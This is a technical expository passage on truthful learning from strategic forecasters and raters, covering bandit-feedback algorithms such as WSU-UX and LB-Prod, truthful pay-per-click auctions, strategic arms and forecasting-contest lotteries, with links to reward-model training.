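How much reward models benefit from information about preference strength depends heavily on where that information comes from. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Training on these stated strengths improved the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the agreement among the four raters instead improved it by 3.0 points. Response times, which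 other research has linked to strength of preference, did not help. Results with simulated labels are more optimistic. Replacing binary labels with five levels raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' two models on the original RewardBench from 76.7 to 81.0 per cent and from 82.4 to 85.8. However, their simulated raters rounded at random so that the labels were correct on average, and real raters have no particular reason to round this way.

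Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask how much better a response is, not how likely it is to be better. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so the probability is close to 1 in both cases. They prove that purely binary comparisons cannot always identify the best model. If one model is better on the first of two prompts and another is better on the second, the comparisons don't show which prompt matters more. Truthful probabilities wouldn't show this either if the rater is certain about both comparisons.

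Researchers asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs. Raters reported that this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than clicking on the better response. A version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that was trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less error than ordinary DPO, although that comparison favours the method trained on amounts. The two versions picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). When the researchers weighted each pair by the amount, the new version scored 56.7 per cent and ordinary DPO scored 52.8 per cent.

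No money changed hands, so raters could name any amount without paying it. The training method fits the difference in reward to the stated amount, so a rater can gain influence over the model by naming a larger one. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. This stops a rater from gaining influence by inflating every answer by the same factor, but not from exaggerating the few comparisons they care about most.

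## Hearing only one expert per round: the regret cost under bandit feedback

WSU needs a report from every expert in every round, which can be expensive. The agency that Mortazavi and colleagues describe pays only one forecaster per event. That forecaster researches the event and forms a belief only after being paid, and the others do no research and report nothing. After the event, the agency can calculate the loss of the forecaster it hired, but not what the others would have lost. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler sees only the result of the machine they play. A developer who sends each comparison to a single rater has the same problem.

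Freeman and colleagues found a truthful algorithm for this setting, but their bound on its regret grows like T^(2/3), whereas √T is achievable when experts are honest. For four years it was unclear whether truthfulness made this gap unavoidable or a different truthful algorithm could close it.

### EXP3 and importance weighting

The standard algorithm for honest experts is EXP3, which the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) credits to Auer and colleagues. EXP3 runs Hedge on estimated losses. It selects expert i with probability πᵢ and then sets

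ℓ̂ᵢ = ℓᵢ/πᵢ for the selected expert, and ℓ̂ᵢ = 0 for everyone else

Importance weighting divides an observed loss by the probability of observing it. If an expert is chosen with probability 0.1 and has a loss of 0.4, its estimated loss is 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.4. The estimates are right on average, although each one may be far off.

The noise does surprisingly little harm to EXP3. Its regret bound contains the average squared estimate, weighted by the experts' shares. Expert i's squared estimate has expected value ℓᵢ²/πᵢ, which is huge when the share πᵢ is small, but weighting it by πᵢ leaves ℓᵢ², so the sum over all experts is at most K. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* derives a regret bound of √(2KT ln K), with η = √(2 ln K / (KT)). This is √K times the bound for Hedge. For 10,000 rounds, the EXP3 bound is about 257 with three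 experts, compared with 148 for Hedge, and about 3,035 with 100 experts, compared with 303.

No algorithm can do much better, even with honest experts. The learner consults some expert at most T/K times on average, which is too few to tell whether that expert's average loss is lower than the others' by about √(K/T). A learner that misses such an advantage for T rounds has regret of about √(KT). The survey gives a lower bound of √(KT)/20 and reports that Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm from the upper bound in 2009. The learner cannot achieve the regret of order ln K that Hedge achieves under the quadratic loss, because that result relies on averaging the experts' reports and the learner hears only one per round.

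EXP3 is not truthful, and it can reward exaggeration more than Hedge does. Importance weighting divides the loss by the expert's share, so an expert with a small share has a much larger effective step size. With three experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0086, but an expert with a share of 0.01 has an effective step size of 0.86. If that expert is selected and believes the outcome has probability 0.7, its best report is about 0.79.

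### WSU-UX

The obvious way to get a truthful algorithm is to put the estimated losses into WSU. But this can produce negative shares. If the learner selects expert i, the next share would be

πᵢ · [1 − η(ℓᵢ/πᵢ − ℓᵢ)] = πᵢ − η(1 − πᵢ)ℓᵢ

A bad forecast reduces an expert's share by a fraction of that share under full information, but by an amount close to η under bandit feedback, however small the share is. If η is 0.01, an expert with a share of 0.005 and a loss of 1 would end up with a share of about −0.005.

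Freeman and colleagues' solution, WSU-UX, adds uniform exploration (the "UX"). With a small probability u, the learner ignores the shares and picks an expert completely at random. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The learner selects expert i with probability qᵢ = (1 − u)πᵢ + u/K.
2. The selected expert reports, and the learner observes the loss ℓᵢ.
3. The learner sets ℓ̂ᵢ = ℓᵢ/qᵢ for that expert and 0 for the others.
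4. Every expert's share becomes πᵢ · [1 − η(ℓ̂ᵢ − Σⱼ πⱼℓ̂ⱼ)].

Since qᵢ is at least u/K, no estimate exceeds K/u. Freeman and colleagues require ηK/u to be at most ½, so no share can fall by more than half in a round.

Suppose three experts have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with u = 0.3 and η = 0.05. The probability of selecting expert 3 is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.24. The learner selects expert 3 and observes a loss of 0.36. The estimated loss is 0.36 / 0.24 = 1.5, and the average of the three experts' estimates, weighted by their shares, is 0.3. Expert 3's share falls to 0.188, and the others rise to 0.5075 and 0.3045.

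WSU-UX is truthful for myopic experts because the selected expert's next share is

πᵢ − η · πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/qᵢ · ℓᵢ

Everything except the loss ℓᵢ is fixed before the expert reports, so the expert's next share is a decreasing linear function of that loss, as under WSU. A proper loss therefore again makes honesty optimal. Exploration doesn't change this, because no report can affect the exploration probability u or each expert's 1/K chance of being chosen during exploration.

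### Where T^(2/3) comes from

The regret proof follows the one for WSU, with estimated losses in place of real ones. It gives

R ≤ uT + ηKT/u + (ln K)/η + 2ηKT

The term uT is the regret from following random experts. The term (ln K)/η comes from starting with equal shares, as in WSU, and 2ηKT comes from noise in the learner's own estimated loss. The problematic term, ηKT/u, comes from noise in the estimates for the best expert. The WSU proof tracks the best expert's share, so that expert's squared estimate enters the bound without the factor πᵢ that keeps it small in EXP3. The squared estimate's expected value can be as large as K/u.

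More exploration reduces this noise but wastes more rounds. Setting u = √(ηK) makes the two costs equal, and Freeman and colleagues then choose η = (ln K / (4T√K))^(2/3). The result, for T of at least K ln K, is

R ≤ 2(4T)^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3)

For three experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3,480, or 0.35 a round, which is worse than the 0.25 a learner would lose each round by always predicting 0.5. WSU-UX needs about 420 million rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.01 with three experts, while EXP3 needs about 66,000.

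Yet WSU-UX did well in practice. Freeman and colleagues ran it on the football forecasts they had used to test WSU, and its regret was only slightly higher than EXP3's. For five forecasters, the theoretical bound is about 419, more than the 267 games in a season. In the first half of their longer simulation, before the best group of experts changed, the two algorithms performed almost identically. These results suggested that a better proof might bring the bound down to √T.

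### Why a better proof could not help

Mortazavi and colleagues showed that it could not. For every permitted choice of η and u, and for large enough T, they found a sequence of losses on which WSU-UX has regret of order T^(2/3).

Two kinds of setting are easy to rule out. If η is below T^(−2/3), the shares change too slowly, and if u is above T^(−1/3), the learner spends too many rounds on random experts. For all other settings, the proof uses two experts:

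- In the first 1 per cent of rounds, expert 1 has a loss of 1 and expert 2 has a loss of 0.
- In the remaining 99 per cent, expert 1 has a loss of 0 and expert 2 has a loss of 1.

Expert 1 is much better overall, but its share of the weight is tiny during the second half of the opening phase. The learner then consults it almost only when exploring, so the estimates of expert 1's loss are usually 0 and occasionally very large.

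An example with a million rounds, η = 0.0025 and u = 0.01 shows why this noise causes regret. Once expert 1's share is negligible, the learner consults it about once in 200 rounds. Each time, the estimated loss is 200 and the update halves the share. This happens about five times in 1,000 rounds, which divides the share by 32. If the learner had observed every loss, WSU would have divided the share by only about 12.

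When expert 1 becomes accurate, its share grows by about 0.25 per cent a round. At that rate, a share that has been divided by 32 takes about 1,390 rounds to recover, compared with 1,000 for one divided by 12. The learner does better than expert 1 by about 1 a round while the share is falling and worse by about 1 a round while it recovers, so every 1,000 bad rounds at a negligible share add about 390 to the regret.

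Lowering η or raising u would reduce this effect, but at a cost elsewhere. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that on this sequence

R ≥ c₁/η + c₂ηKT/u + c₃uT

for some positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. If we multiply the three terms together, η and u cancel, leaving a constant times KT². A sum of three positive numbers is at least three times the cube root of their product, so the regret is at least of order T^(2/3) whatever the settings.

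This probably did not show up in the football data because a season is short and no forecaster there is likely to go from always wrong to always right. The lower bound applies only to WSU-UX. Mortazavi and colleagues left open whether another truthful algorithm could reach √T regret, though they noted that requiring truthfulness leaves few options for designing one.

### Correcting the noise with biased losses

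Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *PRODuctive bandits*, the published version of *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that there was enough room. Their smallest change to WSU-UX alters only the loss estimate for the selected expert:

ℓ̂ᵢ = (ℓᵢ/qᵢ) · (1 − η/qᵢ)

The discount η/qᵢ is largest for the experts the learner rarely consults. Because the discount doesn't depend on the report, the update is still linear in the loss and incentive compatible.

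In the example above, the discount is one half, which lowers the estimated loss from 200 to 100. Each consultation therefore cuts expert 1's share by a quarter instead of a half. Five consultations divide the share by about 4.2, and recovery takes about 580 rounds.

Hedge multiplies a weight by exp(−x), which is roughly 1 − x + x²/2, where x is η times the estimated loss. WSU-UX keeps only 1 − x, and the missing x²/2 matters when estimates are large. A truthful update has to be linear in the loss, so it can't include the square. Zimmert and Marinov therefore lower the best expert's expected estimate by ηℓᵢ/qᵢ. This correction is at least as large as the noise term ηℓᵢ²/qᵢ, because ℓᵢ is at most 1, so it cancels that term in the regret bound. The discount also favours bad experts, but this adds at most 2ηKT to the regret.

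Their theorem states that the modified WSU-UX has regret of order √(KT ln K) when η is of order √(ln K / (KT)). The theorem also sets u to ηK/2, which must be a slip, since the proof relies on a result that requires u to be at least 2ηK. The mistake affects only the constant. With u = 2ηK, the steps of the proof give

R ≤ (ln K)/η + 6ηKT

and the best step size makes this 2√(6KT ln K), or about 890 for three experts and 10,000 rounds.

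### LB-Prod: no importance weighting

Zimmert and Marinov also constructed an algorithm, LB-Prod, that needs neither exploration nor importance weighting. The learner selects an expert s according to the shares and observes the loss ℓₛ. Every share then changes as follows:

next πᵢ = πᵢ · [1 − η(ℓ̃ᵢ − λᵢ)], where λᵢ = πᵢπₛℓₛ / Σⱼ πⱼ²

Here ℓ̃ᵢ is the observed loss ℓₛ if i is the selected expert, and 0 otherwise.

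The update can be understood as a bet. The selected expert stakes a fraction η of its share πₛ and forfeits a fraction ℓₛ of that stake, where ℓₛ is its loss. The learner then divides the forfeited amount, ηπₛℓₛ, among all the experts, including the selected one, in proportion to the squares of their shares.

Suppose the shares are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with η = 0.1. If the learner selects expert 3 and observes a loss of 0.36, expert 3 forfeits 0.0072. The learner divides this amount among all three experts in proportion to their squared shares, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so expert 1 receives about 0.0047, expert 2 about 0.0017 and expert 3 about 0.0008. The new shares are 0.5047, 0.3017 and 0.1936.

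Squaring the shares keeps the bet fair. An expert with share πᵢ is selected with probability πᵢ and pays only when selected, in proportion to πᵢ, so its expected payment is ηπᵢ²ℓᵢ. If all experts have the same loss, each one's expected receipts equal its expected payment, and no share changes on average.

LB-Prod is truthful because the selected expert's next share is again a decreasing linear function of its loss. No share can become negative, since an expert never loses more than a fraction η of it. For any losses between −1 and 1 and any η below 1, the theorem gives

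R ≤ 2 + (K ln T)/η + 2ηT/(1 − η)

With η = √(K ln T / (2T)), the regret is of order √(KT ln T) for any T above (K ln T)/2.

LB-Prod takes its name from the log barrier, an existing method that updates each share πᵢ to πᵢ/[1 + ηπᵢ(ℓ̂ᵢ − λ)], with λ chosen to make the shares add up to 1. LB-Prod is a linear approximation of this rule. It multiplies the importance-weighted loss ℓ̂ᵢ by πᵢ, which cancels the division by πᵢ in ℓ̂ᵢ and leaves only the observed loss.

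LB-Prod avoids the trap in WSU-UX because an expert's share falls more slowly as it shrinks. The algorithm consults an expert less often as its share shrinks, and each consultation reduces that share by at most a fraction η. In the two-expert sequence with a million rounds, the recommended step size is about 0.0037, and expert 1 still has a share of about 0.026 after its 10,000 bad rounds. Under WSU-UX with the settings used above, its share would typically be less than a billionth. Under LB-Prod, expert 1 then recovers in about as many rounds as it took to decline.

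Because of the squares, LB-Prod is not sybilproof. An expert who expects to do worse than the others would lose share about half as fast by splitting it between two accounts. The learner therefore has to keep verifying identities after the first round, which WSU does not require.

### What truthfulness still costs

A third algorithm from the same paper, TS-Prod, removes the remaining logarithm from the main term. Its regret is of order √(KT) + K ln T, and it doesn't need to know T in advance. If the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions and one expert is best, the regret grows only like ln T. TS-Prod scales each update by the square root of the expert's share, which puts it between WSU-UX and LB-Prod. It needs a smaller discount than the modified WSU-UX.

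The table compares the guarantees for three experts. It leaves out TS-Prod because the theorem does not give its constants.

| Algorithm | Truthful for myopic experts | Order of regret | Bound for 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed to guarantee average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | No | √(KT ln K) | 257 | 66,000 |
| WSU-UX | Yes | T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3) | 3,480 | 420 million |
| WSU-UX with biased losses | Yes | √(KT ln K) | 890 | 790,000 |
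| LB-Prod | Yes | √(KT ln T) | 1,520 | 3.6 million |

The T^(2/3) rate therefore came from WSU-UX itself, not from the requirement of truthfulness. For myopic experts and a proper loss, a truthful learner can match √(KT), the best possible growth rate of regret for honest experts. Regret is still larger than under full information by a factor of about √K because the learner hears only one report per round, and this gap would remain even if the experts were honest.

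Truthfulness may still require larger constants in the regret bounds. The truthful algorithms' bounds in the table are at least three times EXP3's, though nobody has shown that they have to be. EXP3's bound also covers only the experts' reports, not their beliefs. Zimmert and Marinov's paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear whether their algorithms would do as well as EXP3 on data like the football forecasts.

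A learner who can hear a few reports per round, but not all of them, falls between the bandit and full-information settings. The 2012 survey describes a result by Mannor and Shamir for honest experts in which selecting one expert also reveals the losses of that expert's neighbours in a network. In the regret bound, the size of the largest group of experts in which no two are neighbours then replaces the number of experts K, up to logarithms. If 100 forecasters work in ten firms, and hiring one reveals the reports of everyone in the firm, the regret is about that of a problem with ten experts. Zimmert and Marinov think their methods could probably extend to such networks, but leave this to future work.

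Their guarantees also depend on experts looking only one round ahead. For forward-looking experts under bandit feedback, the best known truthful algorithm, by Komiyama and colleagues, has regret of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors. It is not known whether a truthful algorithm can do better.

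## Truthful bandit auctions: the regret cost when money is paid

Researchers found regret of order T^(2/3) in online advertising auctions more than ten years before WSU-UX. In that setting, the rate applies to every deterministic truthful auction of a broad kind, not just to one algorithm. Unlike in the expert problem, the participants pay money, and their private information is a value rather than a belief.

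### An auction that has to learn

A search engine has one advertising slot and K advertisers. Each advertiser earns a private value from every click on its ad, but nobody knows at the start how often users will click each ad. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, study an auction that runs as follows:

1. Every advertiser submits one bid, the amount it says a click is worth.
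2. In each of T rounds, the search engine shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks on it. It doesn't find out whether the user would have clicked on any other ad.
3. After the last round, the search engine charges the advertisers.

Suppose a click is worth $1 to advertiser A, whose ad gets clicks 5 per cent of the time, and $2 to advertiser B, whose ad gets clicks 2 per cent of the time. Showing A's ad is worth 5 cents on average and showing B's is worth 4. Regret is the total value lost compared with always showing the best ad. Payments don't affect it, since they only move money from the advertisers to the search engine. If everyone bids honestly, choosing which ad to show is an ordinary bandit problem with regret of order √(KT), up to logarithms.

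An auction is truthful here if bidding honestly maximises an advertiser's value from clicks minus its payment, whatever the others bid and whichever ads users would click on. This is stricter than the condition for experts, whose honest reports only have to be best on average, according to their own beliefs. The auction condition also covers all T rounds, not just the next one.

### Prices that depend on unseen clicks

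A theorem by Myerson, which Archer and Tardos extended, leaves only one way to charge. Let C(z) be the number of clicks an advertiser would get by bidding z, with everything else fixed. The auction can be truthful only if C(z) never falls as z rises. If an advertiser with no value for clicks pays nothing, the payment for a bid of x must be

x · C(x) − ∫₀ˣ C(z) dz

In effect, each click costs the lowest bid that would have won it. To calculate the payment, the search engine has to know how many clicks the advertiser would have received at every lower bid.

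A two-round example shows why this is a problem. The search engine gives each ad a score of 1, shows the ad with the highest bid times score, and halves an ad's score if the user ignores it. Advertiser A bids $3 and B bids $2, so A's ad appears in both rounds, and users click on it both times. If A had bid $1.50, B's ad would have appeared first. B would have kept the slot if the user had clicked. Otherwise, B's bid times score would have fallen to $1 and A would have won the second round. A should therefore pay $4 if the user would have clicked on B's ad in the first round, and $3 if not. Nobody can tell which is right, because B's ad never appeared. *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* calls this the "no-simulation" constraint in its 2013 text.

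### Exploration has to ignore the bids

In the example, the bids decided which ad's click result the search engine saw in the first round, and that result could change which ad appeared in the second. Babaioff and colleagues call a round influential if its click result could change which ad appears later. An auction is exploration-separated if the bids never affect which ad appears in an influential round. The search engine then learns only from rounds in which it chooses the ad without using the bids.

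For two advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues proved that a truthful auction must have this property under four conditions:

- The rule for choosing ads is deterministic.
- Multiplying all bids by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Each choice of ad holds over some range of bids, not just at a single point (non-degeneracy).
- Honest advertisers never lose money by taking part, and the search engine never pays them.

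Conversely, some payments make an exploration-separated rule truthful if an advertiser never loses a round by raising its bid. With three or more advertisers, the theorem requires only a weaker form of separation, in which an advertiser can't raise its bid to change a round that can affect its own later showings. Full separation follows if one advertiser's bid also can't move a round from a second advertiser to a third. It is not known whether the regret bound holds without this extra condition.

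Exploration-separated auctions have regret of at least order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). To see where the exponent of T comes from, suppose that users click on two ads about half the time, but one may have a click rate that is higher by ε. Detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² showings. The auction must choose these showings without using the bids, so if one advertiser values clicks twice as much as the other, each showing of the less valuable ad loses a constant amount of value. But if the search engine explores less and the bids are equal, it can't identify the better ad and loses about ε a round. With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, both losses are about T^(2/3) = 10,000, ignoring constants, compared with √T = 1,000. An ordinary bandit algorithm avoids this tradeoff because it keeps learning from the ads it shows for profit.

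The penalty is even larger on easy problems, where the best ad is ahead of the others by a fixed margin. Ordinary algorithms' regret then grows like ln T, but the regret of a deterministic truthful auction still grows like a power of T.

A simple auction matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The search engine first shows every ad equally often, for free, for a number of rounds fixed in advance. It then gives the remaining rounds to the advertiser with the highest product of bid and clicks. If A bid $1 and got 50 clicks, while B bid $2 and got 20, A wins because its product is 50 and B's is 40. A then pays 40/50, or $0.80, for each later click, and can't lower this price by changing its bid.

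### The same rate for revenue

Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, independently found the same rate for the search engine's lost income, measured against a second-price auction run with known click rates. In the example with A and B, that auction would earn 4 cents a round, the value of showing the second-best ad. The shortfall grows at least like T^(2/3), and a two-phase auction much like the one above achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Devanur and Kakade call the extra factor of T^(1/6) over an ordinary bandit, which is 10 over a million rounds, the "price of truthfulness".

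Their lower bound covers auctions with two bidders that always show an ad and are unaffected by rescaling the bids. In one version, advertisers can change their bids every round and pay immediately, and the auction must be non-degenerate and truthful for every click sequence. In the other, each advertiser bids once and pays at the end. This version doesn't require non-degeneracy, and it still holds if truthful bidding isn't optimal for a small fraction of click sequences. The bound also applies to randomised auctions that are truthful for every outcome of their random choices.

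*Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) extends the lower bound to pages with several ad slots by treating one slot as a special case.

### Resampling the bids

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, recovered √T by letting honesty be optimal only on average over the auction's own coin tosses. Their method turns any rule under which a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's clicks into a truthful auction, and runs that rule only once:

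1. Collect the bids and choose a small probability μ.
2. For each advertiser separately, keep the bid x with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise, draw γ uniformly between 0 and 1 and replace the bid with x · γ^(1/(1−μ)), which is lower.
3. Run the bandit algorithm on the resulting bids.
4. Charge each advertiser its original bid for every click. If step 2 lowered its bid, also give it a rebate of 1/μ times that charge.

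The rebate replaces the integral in the payment formula. The height of a curve at a single random point, suitably scaled, is an unbiased estimate of the area under it. The search engine occasionally tries a lower bid, so it doesn't need to work out what would have happened at lower bids. The exponent 1/(1 − μ) is there because resampling changes the expected number of clicks, and the payments have to match the changed allocation rule.

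Suppose an advertiser values a click at $1 and will get 100 clicks if the bid that reaches the algorithm is at least $0.50, and none otherwise. Let μ be 0.1. If the advertiser honestly bids $1, the auction leaves the bid unchanged nine times in ten, and the advertiser gets 100 clicks and pays $100, so it gains nothing. One time in ten, the auction lowers the bid. With probability 0.464, the lowered bid is still at least $0.50, and the advertiser gets 100 clicks and receives $900 net.

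| Bid | Expected clicks | Expected payment (dollars) | Expected gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 91.5 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| $1.00 (honest) | 94.6 | 48.2 | 46.4 |
| $2.00 | 97.1 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

If no bid exceeds 1, resampling adds at most μKT to the regret, which is K when μ = 1/T. The remaining regret is that of the underlying algorithm. Babaioff and colleagues first used UCB1, a standard method that shows the ad with the highest optimistic estimate, and obtained regret of order √(KT ln T). But with UCB1, honesty is optimal only on average over both users' clicks and the auction's coin tosses. For some click sequences, an advertiser would do better to bid low, miss a round in which nobody clicks, and win the next one. They then designed another algorithm, NewCB, which takes turns showing the ads and drops any that is clearly worse than another. It has regret of the same order, and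 honesty is optimal for every click sequence, on average over the coin tosses alone.

This method makes payments extremely variable. With a million rounds and μ = 1/T, the advertiser in the example would almost certainly pay its full value for every click, but about once in two million auctions it would receive almost $100 million. Its whole expected gain comes from this rare payment. An advertiser who ignored such a small chance would bid below its value, as in any auction where winners pay what they bid. Setting μ = 1/√T reduces the rare payment to about $100,000 and adds at most K√T to the regret, which still grows like √T for a fixed number of advertisers. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no general conversion of this kind has a better worst-case trade-off between lost value and variance, although a particular algorithm might allow one.

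### When the arms themselves cheat

In these auctions, advertisers can misstate their values but can't tamper with the clicks. In other bandit problems, the options themselves (the "arms") control what the learner receives.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, consider arms that keep part of the reward, like contractors who choose how much of a job's value to pass on to the client. Suppose one arm produces 1 each time the learner picks it and another produces 0.8. If they compete, the better arm passes on slightly more than 0.8 and keeps about 0.2 a round. If neither passes on anything, the learner gets nothing and picks them about equally often, so the arms keep 0.5 and 0.4 a round on average, which is more than either gets by competing.

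A no-regret algorithm can't stop the arms from offering nothing, because its regret is zero when they all do. It also helps them collude. If the arms can see each other's payments, each can threaten to pass on everything once the other pays anything. A no-regret learner would then soon move to the more generous arm, so breaking the agreement gains an arm little more than the learner's regret bound. If the arms see only which of them the learner picks, an arm that falls behind can offer a tiny amount to regain its share. Braverman and colleagues showed that for every no-regret algorithm there are cases with an approximate equilibrium in which the learner's average income goes to zero, but they did not show that every equilibrium is this bad.

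The remedy is to give up on low regret in the worst case and use a form of second-price auction. The learner asks each arm for its average reward, then demands the second-highest reported average every round from the arm that reported the highest, and drops that arm if it doesn't pay. Extra rounds at the end, allocated by a logarithmic scoring rule, make honest reports optimal. A losing arm with average μ that reports w pays w once and later earns μ ln w plus a constant, so its net profit is highest at w = μ. The learner earns about 0.8 a round in the example, and no mechanism can guarantee more than the second-highest average. The auction requires stable reward distributions and arms that can sometimes pay out more than they have just received. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) instead forbids such payments and allows the learner to pay a bonus at the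 end.

Standard algorithms perform much better when arms want to be picked often and have a limited budget for making themselves look good. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, give the example of restaurants that offer discounts to win recommendations. If the arms can add a total of B to their rewards, UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling have regret of order max(B, K ln T). Suppose an arm is worse than the best one by 0.1 a round and has a budget of 50. Spread over 500 picks, the budget raises the arm's average by only 0.1, so after that the arm can no longer hide the difference. By then the learner has lost about 50.

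Under UCB, an arm's best strategy is to use its whole budget the first time the learner picks it. The guarantee assumes that true rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions and that nobody can make the best arm look worse. Feng and colleagues note that without the last assumption, an attacker with a budget of order ln T can cause regret proportional to T.

### Which results would apply to paid raters

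The T^(2/3) bound for auctions depends both on payments that require unseen information and on truthfulness for all or nearly all click sequences. Determinism matters because it rules out resampling, which makes honesty exactly optimal on average. Exact truthfulness alone therefore does not cause the bound. Unpaid experts avoid the problem because the learner can update the shares truthfully using only the selected expert's loss, which it observes. Zimmert and Marinov could therefore reach √T without random rebates, though only for experts who look one round ahead.

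A rater who earns a fixed fee per comparison is closer to an unpaid expert than to an advertiser. The developer doesn't have to discover the rater's price, and a rater who wants more work wants a larger share. The auction results matter if raters name their own fees and the developer has to learn who is accurate. The lower bounds don't formally cover this case, but Babaioff and colleagues conjectured in their 2008 paper that the same lack of information affects a very general class of mechanisms. Resampling does extend to contractors who report a cost and get paid, except that it occasionally raises the reported cost instead of lowering a bid.

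Few raters would accept a payment scheme that depends on a tiny chance of a huge sum. A developer might therefore prefer the two-phase design despite its higher regret. In this design, every rater judges the same number of trial comparisons for a fixed fee, and the developer then uses accuracy and asking price to choose among them. This would elicit honest prices, but eliciting honest judgements also requires a proper loss. If raters can save effort by working carelessly, Braverman and colleagues' result is more worrying, because a developer who only compares raters with each other has no regret when all of them are equally careless.

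## Experts who look beyond the next round

WSU and its bandit variants make honesty optimal for experts who care only about the next round, but real experts often look further ahead. A pollster wants business throughout an election season, and a contestant may care only about finishing first.

A more general model lets an expert in round t put any value αₛ ≥ 0 on being selected in each later round s. The expert then chooses reports to maximise the expected value of

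Σₛ αₛ · πᵢₛ, summed over all rounds s after round t

A myopic expert has αₛ = 1 for the next round and 0 for all others. An expert who wants to be selected as often as possible has αₛ = 1 for every later round, and one who cares only about a final prize values only the last selection.

An algorithm is truthful for forward-looking experts if honesty is a best choice however much they value each later round. A designer can check this one later round at a time, as Freeman and colleagues do in their definition, because if honest reports maximise an expert's expected share in each later round, they also maximise any sum of those shares with nonnegative weights.

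### A profitable lie under WSU

WSU fails this test, though only just. In Freeman and colleagues' example, two experts start with equal shares and forecast two events under the quadratic loss. Expert 1 believes 0.7 and then 0.6, while expert 2 reports 0.4 and then 0. Expert 1 cares only about its share after both rounds. If d is expert 2's loss minus expert 1's, the WSU update for two experts is

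next π₁ = π₁ + η · π₁(1 − π₁) · d

In the second round, expert 1 expects d to be 0.36, so it expects to gain 0.36η · π₁(1 − π₁). The product π₁(1 − π₁) is largest when the shares are equal, as they are at the start, so any change in the shares during the first round, in either direction, reduces expert 1's expected gain in the second. Expert 1 therefore benefits from moving its first report towards the rival's 0.4, which makes the shares change slightly less in the first round.

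Reporting δ below its true belief of 0.7 lowers expert 1's expected share by about ηδ²/4 in the first round and raises it by about 0.0113η³δ in the second. The best report is therefore about 0.023η² below 0.7. At a step size of η = 0.5, expert 1 should report 0.694, which raises its expected final share by about four millionths. At η = 0.015, the gain is about 10⁻¹³. Freeman and colleagues state that a report of 0.699 raises the expected final share for step sizes above 0.07. The correct threshold for that report is about 0.149, but smaller lies help at any step size. Freeman and colleagues left open whether WSU ever gives forward-looking experts a larger incentive to lie.

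### A lottery for each event

The first exactly truthful method for experts who look further ahead came from research on forecasting contests. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider K forecasters who report on m events and compete for one prize.

They first show that no deterministic rule can make honesty strictly better than every other report. With m yes-or-no events, there are 2ᵐ possible combinations of outcomes, and so only finitely many sets of combinations in which a forecaster could win. But a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so at least two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by submitting the other.

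Witkowski and colleagues therefore use lotteries. After each event, expert i wins that event's lottery with probability

(1/K) · (1 − ℓᵢ + average loss of the other experts)

The lottery is a wager with equal stakes in which experts receive chances of winning instead of money. Suppose three experts report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the event happens. Their quadratic losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, so they win the lottery with probabilities of 0.463, 0.388 and 0.148.

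The simplest competition picks one event at random and gives the prize to the winner of its lottery. Witkowski and colleagues call this ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. It is truthful even when the events are correlated, but with K forecasters, none can win with a probability above 2/K. Even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 would win at most 2 per cent of the time.

Their other mechanism, I-ELF, holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to the forecaster who wins the most lotteries, breaking ties at random. They called it ELF in the 2018 version of the paper. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

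To see why honesty is optimal under I-ELF, take two experts and three events. Suppose expert 1 expects to win each of the first two lotteries with probability 0.6. It wins both with probability 0.36, which settles the competition in its favour. It wins exactly one with probability 0.48, and the third lottery then decides. If its chance of winning that lottery is q, its overall chance is

0.36 + 0.48q

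Expert 1 therefore wants q as high as possible. Since q falls linearly with expert 1's loss, a proper loss makes the honest report best. Being ahead or behind gives the expert no reason to gamble, because a lottery is worth one win however large the difference in accuracy. In an ordinary contest, the highest total score wins, so a forecaster who is behind may need an extreme report to catch up.

The same argument works with more experts and events. If a better report raises an expert's chance of winning one lottery, the rivals' chances fall by the same total, split equally among them. Winning a lottery can't hurt the expert overall, and there is always some chance that the win decides the competition. However, the argument relies on a strong assumption about the expert's beliefs, that the 0.36 and 0.48 stay the same whatever happens in the third event.

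### From a competition to a learner: ELF-X

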